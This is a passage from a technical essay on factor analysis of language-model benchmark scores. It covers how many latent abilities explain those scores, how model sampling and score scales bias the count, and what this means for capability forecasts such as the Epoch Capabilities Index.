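Smola instead asked how many benchmarks a new model has to run before its remaining scores become predictable. The method chooses benchmarks one at a time, each time adding the one that makes the selection most representative of the others. "Submodular" in the title refers to diminishing returns, meaning that a benchmark helps less when the selection already contains similar ones. A linear regression based on the estimated correlations then predicts the remaining scores, with no limit on rank.

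The table shows R², the share of the variance in held-out models' scores that the predictions explain. An R² of zero means the predictions are no better than guessing the benchmark's average score, and a negative R² means they are worse. The embedding models in the second row turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison. The last row covers an earlier, smaller version of the BenchPress table.

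| Table | Cells filled | 1 benchmark | 5 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks | 5 at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,452 models, 57 MMLU subjects | 100% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 263 embedding models, 56 tasks | 77% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 118 models, 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards | 31% | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 83 models, 49 benchmarks (BenchPress) | 34% | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

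On MMLU, a model's score on one subject almost determines its scores on the other 56, and five subjects picked at random predict the rest nearly as well as five chosen deliberately. The first two principal components cover 90% of the variance in MMLU scores, compared with six for the embedding tasks and eight for the pooled benchmarks. As before, these counts include unique variance.

R² rises as benchmarks are added even if there is only one factor, because more scores average out more noise, so the rise doesn't show how many factors there are. With a single factor and a communality of 0.79 for every benchmark, R² would be 0.62 with one benchmark, 0.75 with five and 0.77 with ten. If one factor with equal loadings gave the 0.86 on MMLU, it would give 0.92 with ten subjects, slightly less than the actual 0.95. Further factors could explain the difference, but so could the selection method,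 which tends to pick subjects that the earlier picks predict badly and then no longer counts them as targets.

Another of Smola's selection rules maximises the R² expected if the estimated correlations were exact. With five benchmarks on the BenchPress table, the expected R² was 0.76, but the actual R² was −0.09. On MMLU, both were 0.92. The BenchPress table is sparse, and too few models have scores on the same benchmarks for its correlations to be reliable. A rule that chooses k from those correlations is therefore unreliable too.

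This is consistent with the 4.6-point median error of BenchPress. Zeng and Papailiopoulos left half of each model's scores visible, about 15 on average, while Smola's held-out models had at most five visible scores and often fewer. R² also uses squared errors, so a few large errors can outweigh many good predictions, whereas the median error doesn't depend on how large the worst errors are.

Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, tested a predictor with no fixed rank on the same four tables. They trained their neural network, MatrixFormer, on more than a million artificial tables, some with a few strong dimensions and others with a long tail of weak ones. It infers the structure of a new table from the visible cells. The comparison below uses up to 15 visible scores per held-out model and gives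 the error in standard deviations.

| Table | MatrixFormer | Linear predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Embedding tasks | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Pooled benchmarks | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| BenchPress | 0.91 | 1.18 |

The linear predictor uses every estimated correlation with very little regularization. This works on the two dense tables, which have enough data to estimate the correlations, but fails on the sparse ones. Part of the gap on the pooled benchmarks comes from one extreme score. A held-out model scored 15 standard deviations above the average on a benchmark that only two of the other models had taken, and the linear predictor used that score as an input. Without the group of held-out models that included this one, the errors were 0.60 and 0.64.

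Saha and colleagues did not compare ranks, so their results can't be used to estimate k. But the results suggest that a low rank helps on sparse tables mainly because it constrains the predicted scores, which other methods can do without fixing a rank. A best rank of two in a table with 77% of its cells empty may therefore be due as much to the shortage of scores as to how the models differ.

### Large errors behind a low median

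Half of the predictions were off by more than the median error of 4.6 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos needed intervals about 20 points wide to contain 80% of the hidden scores, and about 35 points wide to contain 95%. The typical error was about forty times larger for the hardest model to predict than for the easiest.

Errors are likely to be large on benchmarks that share little variance with the rest. A factor model can't predict the variance unique to one benchmark, so its predictions for such a benchmark move towards the average score. The median or mean error over all benchmarks can hide these large errors. If a predictor is off by 4 points on 95 benchmarks and by 20 on the other five, its median error is 4 points and its mean error is only 4.8.

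Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for unusual benchmarks by finding the best single predictor of each benchmark's scores. The median correlation between a benchmark and its best predictor was 0.97. The lowest in their table was 0.62, for a collection of safety tests, where the best predictor left more than 60% of the variance unexplained. For ComplexFuncBench, a test of using software tools, the best predictor had a correlation of 0.85, but its predictions were off by a median of 11 points.

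Even high correlations can be misleading, because some are based on only five models. With five models, about one unrelated benchmark in 20 would correlate at 0.88 or more in absolute value by chance, and the search picks the best of up to 132 benchmarks. For example, GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web research, correlate at 0.99 across five leading models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute this to the small, uniform sample rather than to any real similarity between the tasks.

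Counting revealed scores as predictions can also make the error look smaller. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that five well-chosen benchmarks predict the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.9 points. They chose the five using the same table on which they measured this error, and they counted the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. Revealed scores can make up as much as 16% of the total, so the median error on the scores that BenchPress had to predict would be higher.

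## How the sample of models and the score scale change the count

The number of factors, k, depends on which models are sampled as well as on their abilities. A psychologist who analyses test scores usually draws people from a fairly stable population and expects the result to hold for the rest of it. Kearns doubts that language models form such a population. Developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests, new models replace old ones within months, and a model's size, which its developer chooses, affects most of its scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), which reduced the scores of 77 models to a few principal components, warns that this kind of analysis "depends heavily on the set of models and benchmarks chosen".

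### Models from different years

Suppose two benchmarks are uncorrelated among models from the same year. Scores on each have a standard deviation of 10 points within a year, and the average on each rises by 20 points a year. In a table with equal numbers of models from four consecutive years, the yearly averages have a variance of 500 and the differences within years add 100, so the two benchmarks correlate at 500/600 = 0.83. An analyst who pools the years will find a strong general factor that doesn't exist in any single year.

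Epoch AI computed rank correlations for 15 benchmarks, each pair of which had at least five models in common, and found a median of 0.73. It warns that benchmarks with few scores spread over many years tend to correlate more highly. METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Epoch AI adds that current models differ on METR Time Horizons and on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, even though both correlate highly with other benchmarks.

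The ten invented benchmarks use Epoch AI's median correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them, so part of their large general factor may come from differences between generations of models. The table below shows the effect of choosing models that are closer together or further apart in general strength. Before standardising, only the variance of the general factor changes, while the unique variances and the contrast between the groups stay the same.

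| Variance of the general factor | Correlation within groups | Correlation between groups | Second eigenvalue | Factors by parallel analysis, 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as large | 0.38 | 0.05 | 2.25 | 2 |
| As before | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Twice as large | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 1 |

Every row has two underlying factors, but parallel analysis detects the second only among models of similar strength. BIC and sBIC would give two in every row, because the strength of the general factor hardly affects them. An analyst who uses parallel analysis could therefore get a higher count by leaving out old models.

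The true k can also change with the sample of models. Epoch AI found a minor dimension that separates Anthropic's models from OpenAI's, and a table with only one developer's models might not contain it.

Some samples have a much weaker general factor. *ReLE* (2026) tested Chinese models on 22 dimensions of capability and found an average correlation of only 0.26. If every pair correlated at that value, the first component would account for 29% of the variance, compared with about 75% in several of the published tables. Both the models and the tests differ from those in other studies, so we can't tell which is responsible. Some score differences also reflect something other than ability. Multi-agent systems scored 74.8 on tool use and commercial models 62.4, which *ReLE* attributes mainly to how well the systems matched the expected answer format.

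### Krakauer on the general factor over time

Krakauer measured how much of the general factor comes from release dates, using a table of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. The table is 42% full, and only 19 models have scores on all five main benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and the programming test HumanEval). For those 19 models, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance.

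Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysed the deviations from it. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. All ten correlations among the deviations were still positive, and the first component accounted for 77% of their variance. A general factor therefore remains after removing steady progress, though a straight line can't remove sudden jumps, such as the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024.

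The comparison between periods is less reliable. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 77% among seven models from April to September 2024. Krakauer calls this drop the fall of the general factor and attributes it to developers diverging as they adopted new architectures, reasoning methods and tools.

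Seven models are too few to establish such a change. The two percentages correspond to average correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72, and a single correlation of 0.9 among seven models has a 95% interval from about 0.46 to 0.99. Progress over time could also have contributed to the fall, though Krakauer argues that dates can't explain it because models within a period are only months apart. One period lasts 13 months and the other six, and MATH scores were rising by 34 points a year, so progress could have raised the correlations more in the longer period. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods. As models approach the top of a benchmark, noise makes up more of the difference between them, which lowers correlations even without specialisation.

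For models released after September 2024, the first component accounted for 64% of the variance on four benchmarks, but this figure is based on only four models. With so few models, at most three components can have any variance, so their eigenvalues, which add up to 4, average 1.33. The second eigenvalue was 1.41, barely above that average. Krakauer reports it as 1.88, on a scale where the eigenvalues add up to 5.33, and treats the result as descriptive only.

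Parallel analysis kept one component in all seven of the tables where Krakauer could apply it. On the five benchmarks, the size of the first eigenvalue guaranteed this result. The first eigenvalue was 4.50 out of a total of 5, so the second could be at most 0.50, which is below the 1.48 threshold for keeping it.

Krakauer also removed the first component and found that the ten correlations between the remaining scores averaged −0.24, with seven of them negative. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models trade one skill against another, but the average would be almost the same without any trade-off. The first component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so removing it leaves each model with five scores that add up to roughly zero. Five variables of equal variance that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, even if they contain only noise.

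The differences between pairs of benchmarks are more informative. After the time trend was removed, GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.90 and MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86, but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at only 0.47. A second factor that separates routine problems from hard ones could explain this pattern, although 19 models are too few to be sure.

### Kearns on model size

Kearns did something similar for model size with a far larger sample, 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. For each of the 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the logarithm of the parameter count, then analysed the deviations from the curve.

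| | Original scores | After removing size |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| First eigenvalue | 11.70 | 9.34 |
| Factors by parallel analysis | 5 | 6 |

Size clearly accounts for part of the general factor, but these numbers don't support Kearns's stronger conclusion that it is best explained as a proxy for size. The first eigenvalue falls by only a fifth, from 62% of the total variance to 49%, so one dimension still covers about half the variance among models of equal size. Some of that dimension may still reflect resources, since two models with the same number of parameters can differ a lot in how much text they were trained on. The curves explained only 12% of the variance on the task about liars and 52% on the task they fitted best.

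The sixth factor barely exceeds its threshold. The dominant factor may have hidden it before size was removed, since removing size raises the average of the other 18 eigenvalues from 0.41 to 0.54. Kearns used five factors in all later analyses.

### Ceilings, guessing and the log-odds scale

The scale used to record scores can create factors by itself. In the earlier example of a curved relation, one ability exactly determined the scores on an easy and a hard benchmark, yet the two benchmarks correlate at only 0.80 when equal numbers of models are at each of the ability's three levels. Five easy and five hard benchmarks of this kind, each with a unique variance of 0.21, would correlate at 0.79 within each group and about 0.63 between groups. An analyst would find two factors, as in the ten invented benchmarks, and might take them for two abilities.

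Ceiling effects can also hide factors. If every model in the table scored about 97% on the benchmarks in group B, the differences between models on those benchmarks would be mostly noise, and the contrast with group A would disappear.

Log-odds remove the curve in this example, and on multiple-choice tasks an analyst can also allow for guessing. Kearns's tasks have between two and 19 answer options. If s is the score and c the chance of guessing correctly, the transformed score is, apart from constants that don't affect correlations,

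log[(s − c) / (1 − s)]

The transformation magnifies noise in weak models' scores near the guessing level. On a task with two options, a rise from 52% to 58% adds 1.5 to the transformed score, while a rise from 72% to 78% adds 0.5. With 250 questions, luck typically shifts a score near 50% by about three points. The logarithm is undefined for scores at or below the guessing level, so the analyst has to adjust them first.

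Kearns fitted five factors on both scales, and the choice of scale changed their relative size a great deal:

| Scores | Model size included | Largest factors' shares of the common variance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 72%, 16% |
| Log-odds | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Log-odds | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The middle row shows that the log-odds scale removes the dominant factor on its own, and that adding model size changes almost nothing. Kearns instead attributes the removal to including model size.

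A general factor may still exist on the log-odds scale. Kearns used a rotation that lets factors correlate, and this kind of rotation can split up a general factor, as it did with the ten invented benchmarks. In the version that includes size, all three large factors rise with the parameter count, which explains between 38% and 55% of the variance in each, so they probably correlate with one another. The two smallest factors together account for only about 9% of the common variance, so fewer than five factors might be enough on this scale. Kearns did not repeat parallel analysis on the log-odds to check this.

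Kearns also tested whether the factors help predict scores on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the factors from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of the task's scores to learn how it depends on the factors, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error across tasks was 1.16 with the factors, 1.47 with five principal components and 3.56 with model size alone. The factors did better than the components on 12 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637).

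One task, which asks when a person could have visited a place, accounts for about 70% of the difference. Without it, the errors are 0.89 and 0.99. Kearns's significance test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same tasks. A paired test on the published errors gives p of about 0.18, which is still not significant. The comparison also can't show which difference between the methods helped, because the factors came from log-odds and used model size, while the components came from the original scores without model size.

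### Copies of the same model

Thousands of rows on a public leaderboard represent fewer independent models, because some rows are variants of the same base model. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) describes an experiment with 20 variants of one base model, made with different fine-tuning data, training lengths and random seeds. A leaderboard would list them as 20 rows, although they share a single pretraining run. According to the paper, the 190 pairs of variants are not 190 independent observations.

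A rough formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose the models come in families of m, and a share ρ of the variance in scores lies between families. For normally distributed scores, a covariance computed from n models is then about as precise as one from

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²)

independent models. Kearns's 4,395 models have 64 architectures, or about 69 models each. If each architecture were one family and half the variance lay between families, the table would be worth about 245 independent models. If a fifth did, it would be worth about 1,200. The largest eigenvalue expected from random data would rise from about 1.14 with 4,395 models to about 1.63 with 245, and the weakest of Kearns's five factors might then fail. Real families vary in size, and one architecture can include several base models, so the true figure could be well above or below these.

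Copies can also distort the correlations. If hundreds of people upload variants of a base model that is unusually good at mathematics, the mathematics benchmarks will correlate more strongly with each other. This may not happen often, since Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with strict and loose filters for near-copies. In their case, the copies mainly made the table look more informative than it was.

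Another approach keeps the copies and accounts for their base model. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, treated the base model as a common cause of the scores of more than 1,500 leaderboard models on six benchmarks. They found three factors, with general problem-solving affecting instruction-following, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning. An ordinary factor model can support at most three factors with six benchmarks, so the result can't rule out a larger number.

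### One ability or many

Differences in date and size explain part of the dominant dimension, but not why larger and newer models improve on so many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI offers two explanations, a "deep" world with one underlying ability and a "contingent" world in which developers work on many separate abilities. Early large language models resemble the deep world, because they were trained only to predict text but overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, resembles the contingent world. Today developers spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which suggests that they have to pay for each ability separately, although such training might also carry over to other tasks.

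The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised a similar problem in 1916. Spearman had explained the correlations among mental tests by a single general ability. Thomson replied that many independent abilities would produce the same correlations if each test drew on a large share of them.

The argument is easy to put into numbers. Suppose there are N independent abilities of equal variance, and a benchmark score is the sum of those it uses. If one benchmark uses a random fraction a of the abilities and another a random fraction b, they have about abN in common. Their covariance is then proportional to abN and their variances to aN and bN, so the correlation is

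abN / √(aN × bN) = √a × √b

A one-factor model with loadings √a and √b predicts exactly this. If there are 1,000 independent abilities and each benchmark uses a random 79% of them, every pair of benchmarks correlates at about 0.79, and k is one.

In Thomson's account, the abilities vary independently, but the benchmarks draw on some of the same ones. Epoch AI's contingent world doesn't require this overlap. Each benchmark could depend on a separate ability, and the abilities would still rise together because developers with more money, data and computing power improve all of them. The factor f in x = Λf + e then represents the developer's overall effort. Krakauer adds another possible source of the correlation, which is that large models all learn from overlapping collections of internet text.

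### Evidence from training experiments

Score tables can't separate these explanations, but an experiment could. A researcher could train identical copies of one model, each on a single domain for the same length of time, and test every copy on all the domains. If one ability lies behind all the scores, a copy trained on programming should also improve at law and mathematics. If the abilities are separate, most of its gain should be in programming. The experiment would need a control group of copies trained on unrelated text, because almost any fine-tuning can teach a model to answer in the expected format.

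*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) has some evidence of this kind. The similarity between the training data and the test task barely predicted how much a model gained from fine-tuning (correlation 0.11, not significant). When models were trained only on English data, their gains on the English, Chinese and Japanese versions of MMLU were also correlated. Both results suggest broad transfer, but the similarity measure compares wording rather than the abilities the tasks require, and the three versions of MMLU test largely the same knowledge. Fine-tuning may also have improved the way the models answered more than their abilities.

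Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same preparation for each benchmark by fine-tuning it on that benchmark's training questions before testing it. They used 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, which made 1,464 fine-tuned models. The table shows how much of the variance the leading components explained before and after fine-tuning.

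| Models | Component | Tested as released | Tested after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 | First | 70% | 86% |
| All 61 | Second | 13% | 7% |
| Qwen family only | First | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen family only | Second | 9% | 2% |

The model rankings also became more consistent across benchmarks, with agreement rising for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Much of the variation beyond the first dimension therefore seems to come from how much each model had already practised the kind of task in the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect without a training set. Adapting each model with one example, and then with reinforcement learning on the test questions, made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks much more similar. So a second factor in an ordinary score table may reflect which models had practised which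 tasks, and it could shrink if developers all trained on the same tasks.

Models' scores on the dimension that remains after equal preparation rise with pretraining compute. For base models, even the accuracy of text prediction before fine-tuning correlates with benchmark results afterwards. Pretraining therefore looks like a common source of the general factor. But the sampled models' pretraining compute varies by several orders of magnitude, and such a wide range inflates the first component. Most of the benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so the result may not extend to long agentic tasks.

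A common source doesn't have to be a single ability, because more pretraining could improve many separate abilities at once, as in Thomson's account. Researchers could test this by training models with the same amount of computing but leaving one domain, such as mathematics, out of the training text. If the abilities are separate, this should lower scores on mathematics and on tasks that use it, and leave other scores largely unchanged.

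## What the number of factors means for forecasts

If many separate abilities lie behind the general factor, developers could start to improve some of them faster than others. A forecast based on one factor would then be too low for some benchmarks and too high for others.

A factor model becomes a forecast in four steps:

1. Fit the model to the score matrix and estimate each AI model's value on every factor.
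2. Relate those values to something a forecaster can know or assume in advance, such as the release date, the number of parameters or the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model).
3. Extend that relation to a later date or a larger model.
4. Use the loadings to convert the extended factor values back into benchmark scores.

The number of factors, k, matters most in the third step, because each factor needs its own trend. A forecaster who leaves out a factor is assuming that it will keep moving with the others as it did in the past.

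### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known forecasts of this kind use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. On the log-odds scale the equation is a straight line in C, so this is a one-factor model with α as the loading.

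Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Many pairs of benchmarks have few or no models in common, so the method links them through other benchmarks. Suppose all slopes are 1. One model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 50% on a newer one, so the newer one is two units harder. A second model scores 88% on the newer benchmark and 50% on a third, so the third is two units harder than the newer one. The second model was never tested on the old benchmark, but its expected score there is 98%.

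This chain works only if all three benchmarks measure the same ability. With two factors, the links would have to hold for each factor separately, which requires more overlap between benchmarks.

The current index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It now uses a Bayesian fit with a separate noise level for each benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Neither version uses release dates or compute in the fit, so the index's steady rise over time was found rather than assumed.

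The last step of a forecast is to convert a predicted ECI into expected benchmark scores. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model therefore needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI extended the trend of the best models to an ECI of 170 on 1 January 2027 (90% interval 166 to 176). At 170, the expected scores are 88% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI. The ECI interval corresponds to 84% to 92% on WeirdML, but the real uncertainty is larger because a model's score also depends on the benchmark's unique variance.

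### What the index predicts

Ho and colleagues tested the index against a measure it doesn't include, the time horizon estimated by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. The index explained 85% of the variance, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Six single benchmarks did better than the index, but none had data for more than 13 models.

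Some of this agreement may come only from release dates, so checking the prediction among models from the same year would be a stricter test.

The index also reproduces most of the scores that go into it, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The remaining errors differ by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence of specialisation. This pattern resembles the minor component in Epoch AI's earlier analysis.

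### Observational scaling laws

An earlier method used three components instead of one factor. A scaling law describes how performance improves with compute, and researchers usually estimate it by training one family of models at several sizes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, instead used 77 existing models from 21 families. The method has three parts:

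- A few principal components summarise each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks.
- Within a family, each component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.
- The log-odds of success on some other task are a weighted sum of the components, with the same weights for every family.

In Ruan and colleagues' analysis, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in benchmark scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. They kept three because of this high share and because three predicted best in most of their experiments. The prediction results are the better reason, since the 97% includes variance unique to individual benchmarks.

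In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and used it to predict the scores of the other 30. Earlier researchers had thought that ability on some of the target tasks, such as unscrambling words, appeared suddenly at a certain scale. With this many models, accuracy followed a smooth curve, and the components predicted the stronger models' accuracy much better than compute did. They also predicted scores on two collections of agentic tasks, but held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and only GPT-4 on the other.

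They had chosen the number of components partly based on how well it did in such tests, which could make the errors look a little too small. A later check avoids this problem, because they published their fitted equations in May 2024 and then applied them to 20 models collected by September. These included Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used for the fit. The predictions for the "sudden" tasks remained accurate.

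All of these tests start from the new model's actual scores on the standard benchmarks. They are good evidence that the relation between components and other tasks holds for stronger models. But forecasting future capabilities also requires predicting the components of a model that doesn't exist yet, which these tests don't cover.

### Predicting models before training

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, tried to do that. The name is short for "skills scaling laws", and a skill is a factor in the sense used here. Each skill depends on a model's size, the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data, and its family:

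skill = family's starting level + a × log(size) + b × log(tokens) + c × log(size) × log(tokens)

The coefficients a, b and c differ between skills but are the same for all families. Testing one model from a family is therefore enough to set the family's starting levels, and the equation then predicts the skills of its larger models. Loadings convert these skills into scores on 12 benchmarks.

Maia Polo and colleagues held out all but the smallest model in one family at a time, then predicted the larger models' scores. Predictions based on a few shared skills had similar or lower errors than predictions based on a separate skill for every benchmark. This is plausible because, with 12 benchmarks and three skills, the small model's scores are used to estimate only three starting levels instead of 12, so noise in any one score matters less.

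The number of skills, k, was chosen by prediction error, and three skills gave the lowest error for the model families tested on all 12 benchmarks. These skills were named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. With two skills, instruction following merged with the others.

The three skills respond differently to resources. Reasoning depends mainly on model size, while knowledge depends strongly on both size and the amount of training text. Using extra compute for more training text instead of a larger model should therefore improve knowledge more than reasoning. A forecast with one factor and total compute as its only input would miss this difference.

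*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation for the skills but treats each family's starting levels as random draws from a normal distribution. This allows it to calculate prediction intervals that account for uncertainty in the coefficients, the family's starting levels and the score itself. The intervals treat k as known, so they do not account for the possibility that it is wrong.

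Cai and colleagues use AIC to choose the number of factors, k. AIC is designed for accurate prediction, so it is better suited to forecasting than to estimating the true number of factors. However, surplus factors undermine the derivations of both AIC and BIC.

Their theory treats model families as the independent draws, which partly solves the problem of related models in the same table. But they count a base model and its fine-tuned version as two families, so the 146 families from the newer version of the Open LLM Leaderboard are not all independent.

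### The cost of an omitted factor

Suppose a benchmark loads 0.8 on a general factor and 0.3 on a second, uncorrelated factor. For years the general factor has risen by 0.6 standard deviations a year while the second has stayed flat, so the benchmark score has risen by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 standard deviations a year. A one-factor forecast extends this rate.

Developers then change their training, and the second factor starts to rise by 0.5 standard deviations a year. This adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations to the score's yearly rise, bringing it to 0.63, and the forecast falls further short by 0.15 each year. If one standard deviation is 20 percentage points, the forecast is 3 points too low after one year and 9 points too low after three.

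The shortfall comes from the change in the second factor's pace, and not from its existence. Let g₁ and g₂ be the new yearly growth of the two factors, λ₂ the benchmark's loading on the second, and r the amount by which the second used to rise for each unit of the first. The yearly shortfall is

λ₂ × (g₂ − r × g₁)

In the example, r was zero. If the second factor had always risen by 0.5 a year, r would be 0.5/0.6 and the shortfall would be zero, because the one-factor trend in the benchmark's past scores would already have included the second factor's contribution. An omitted factor, even one with a large loading, therefore does little harm until a shift in training priorities stops the factors from moving together.

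A two-factor model fitted before the change would have produced the same error, because it would have extended the second factor's flat trend. Its advantage is that once a few new models show the second factor rising, the forecaster can apply the new trend to every benchmark that loads on it.

How soon this helps depends on how precisely the scores measure the second factor. In the ten invented benchmarks, the second factor is the contrast between groups A and B, with loadings of ±0.235. If the loadings are known, estimates from one model's ten scores have a standard error of 0.17 for the general factor and 0.62 for the contrast.

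Suppose the contrast starts to rise by 0.5 a year and a new model comes out about every five weeks. The table shows how much error each choice adds to a forecast for a group A benchmark, in standard deviations per year ahead.

| Scores since the change | Ignoring the new trend | Estimating the new trend |
|---|---|---|
| One year, 10 models | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Two years, 20 models | 0.12 | 0.05 |

After one year, the estimated trend is so noisy that ignoring it gives slightly better forecasts, but after two years including it is clearly better. Real models released at the same time also differ on the contrast, so it would take longer for the trend to improve forecasts.

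The index would not reflect the change. The contrast raises scores in group A by 0.12 standard deviations a year and lowers those in group B by the same amount, so the average stays the same. A forecaster who tracks only the index could predict it correctly every year while making larger and larger errors about both groups.

### Checks of past index forecasts

Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on their capability scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). From this rate they projected a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5, which they converted to a time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). These seem to be 168-hour weeks. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, which is close to a year of full-time work.

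Scores from October 2026 allow a check of the forecast after one year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the current index, so one unit is about 24 points. This conversion puts the other models listed in the paper within two and a half points of their current values. On the current index, the forecast was therefore growth of about 13 points a year, reaching about 165.5 in October 2026.

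Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had scores of 166 on 23 October, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra above them, so the forecast was only slightly low. Epoch AI's trend from September 2026 put the figure for that week at 167.2, with a 90% interval from 163.7 to 173.1, which also fits. This second check is easier because the trend was extended less than two months past the date of its data.

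A forecast made in September 2024 would have been less accurate. Ho and colleagues repeated their method using only the data available then, and it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that month as a hard test because it was when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's later analysis, the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and the best reasoning models by 14. If the slower trend had continued from September 2024, the top score would have been about 145 two years later, but it was above 162.

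A one-factor index can't show whether reasoning training sped up progress on everything or mainly raised an ability that many of the benchmarks depend on. Ho and colleagues note that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. If a second factor has positive loadings on most of the benchmarks in an index, a rise in that factor looks like faster general progress, and the mix of benchmarks affects the measured acceleration. In their method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though no model had changed.

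The index also doesn't reliably detect such changes. Ho and colleagues built a detector for sudden bends in the trend. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the pace within two to three months, but it also flagged an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

### One factor or several

The successful one-year forecast supports using a single factor to forecast the overall level of the best models. Benchmark scores measure the general factor most precisely, and every benchmark can help estimate its trend. Linking easy and hard benchmarks also extends that trend over several years, whereas many single benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models reach the top scores. A secondary factor often depends on a handful of benchmarks, so its trend is shorter and noisier.

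Forecasts for particular kinds of work are different, because current models have uneven profiles. Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI explains that a mathematics index of 160 means that the model does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these values:

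| Model | General index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

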